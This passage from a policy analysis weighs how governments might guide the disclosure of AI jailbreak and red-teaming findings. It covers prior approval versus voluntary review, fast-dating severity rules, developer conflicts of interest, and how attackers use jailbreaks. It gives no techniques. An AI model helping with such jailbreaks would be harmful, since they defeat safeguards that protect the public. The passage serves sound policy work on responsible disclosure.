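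A general licensing rule for AI would cover far more than the few findings that justify approval before publication. It would delay criticism of companies, and officials could use it to suppress evidence about a model that they had approved or wanted to use. Criminals would ignore it. Supporters of prior approval still have a serious argument, because a published recipe cannot be withdrawn, and a researcher who underestimates its danger takes that risk for everyone. Belgium already requires researchers to get its cyber security centre's consent before they publish a flaw.

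The agencies might also lack the capacity. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported that CAISI's director resigned on 20 July, the third to leave in six months, and that the government had left the centre out of its newest body for coordinating AI safety. A small agency with unstable leadership could soon have a backlog, which would delay the release of findings to the public.

A voluntary review would keep most of the benefits. Researchers with high-severity findings could ask the agencies for advice, and the agencies would have 15 business days to reply with reasons. If the agencies missed the deadline, the researcher could proceed under the ordinary rules. Officials who wanted to block publication would have to use an existing law and persuade a court. Some researchers would still avoid the review, because publishing against official advice could make it harder to claim good faith later. The government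 could reassure them by promising not to treat disagreement alone as evidence of bad intent.

### Would the rules become outdated?

Detailed rules would probably go out of date within months. CNAS reports that by January 2026, more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming had failed to find a universal jailbreak of Anthropic's defences. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute found one for GPT-5.5 in six hours. The tests involved different companies, so they do not measure the change exactly, but a rule based on the assumption that such jailbreaks were rare would have looked wrong by April.

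The main text should therefore contain the lasting principles, such as rating outputs separately from attacks. Examples and severity thresholds could go in an annex that officials revise every six months. Because frequent revisions create uncertainty, researchers should be able to rely on the version in force when they began testing. Before publishing, they should also check the newest version, because an output may have become more or less dangerous during a long project.

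### Could developers write the rules for themselves?

Developers know the most about their safeguards, and a drafter who ignored developers might require fixes that nobody can make. But developers also have a strong interest in the outcome. Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that a company advertising its model's resistance to attack has a reason to play down a successful jailbreak. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm, though it withdrew its support after public criticism.

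Researchers have interests too, since people who build careers on discovering flaws may value publication more highly than the public would.

A government could publish every comment it receives on a draft and include independent researchers and users on the panel that revises it. No developer should be able to veto a severity rating. The clearinghouse that Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose would pay rewards with money from the companies whose flaws it assessed. A fixed levy would give those companies less influence than voluntary contributions, which they could withdraw after a bad result.

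### Would the guidance help attackers?

An attacker could use the guidance to pose as a legitimate researcher, with a research plan and the right vocabulary, and ask for restricted data. Identity checks would stop some attackers but not a patient group with a real university affiliation. The rules for high-severity material should therefore limit how many people receive it, even among those who pass the checks.

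Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used them in attacks. Attackers' interest in jailbreaks makes it more urgent to report flaws to developers, and also makes careless publication more harmful.

Without official guidance, researchers who cannot find a contact or will not sign a permanent non-disclosure agreement sometimes post jailbreaks on social media. Anthropic has warned that a lack of paid reporting channels could lead people to sell jailbreaks on the black market. Guidance could reduce both problems if researchers found the official route quick and safe enough to use. A government could check whether it was working by publishing how many reports the coordinator receives, how long fixes take and how often an attack appears online before the model's developer has fixed it.
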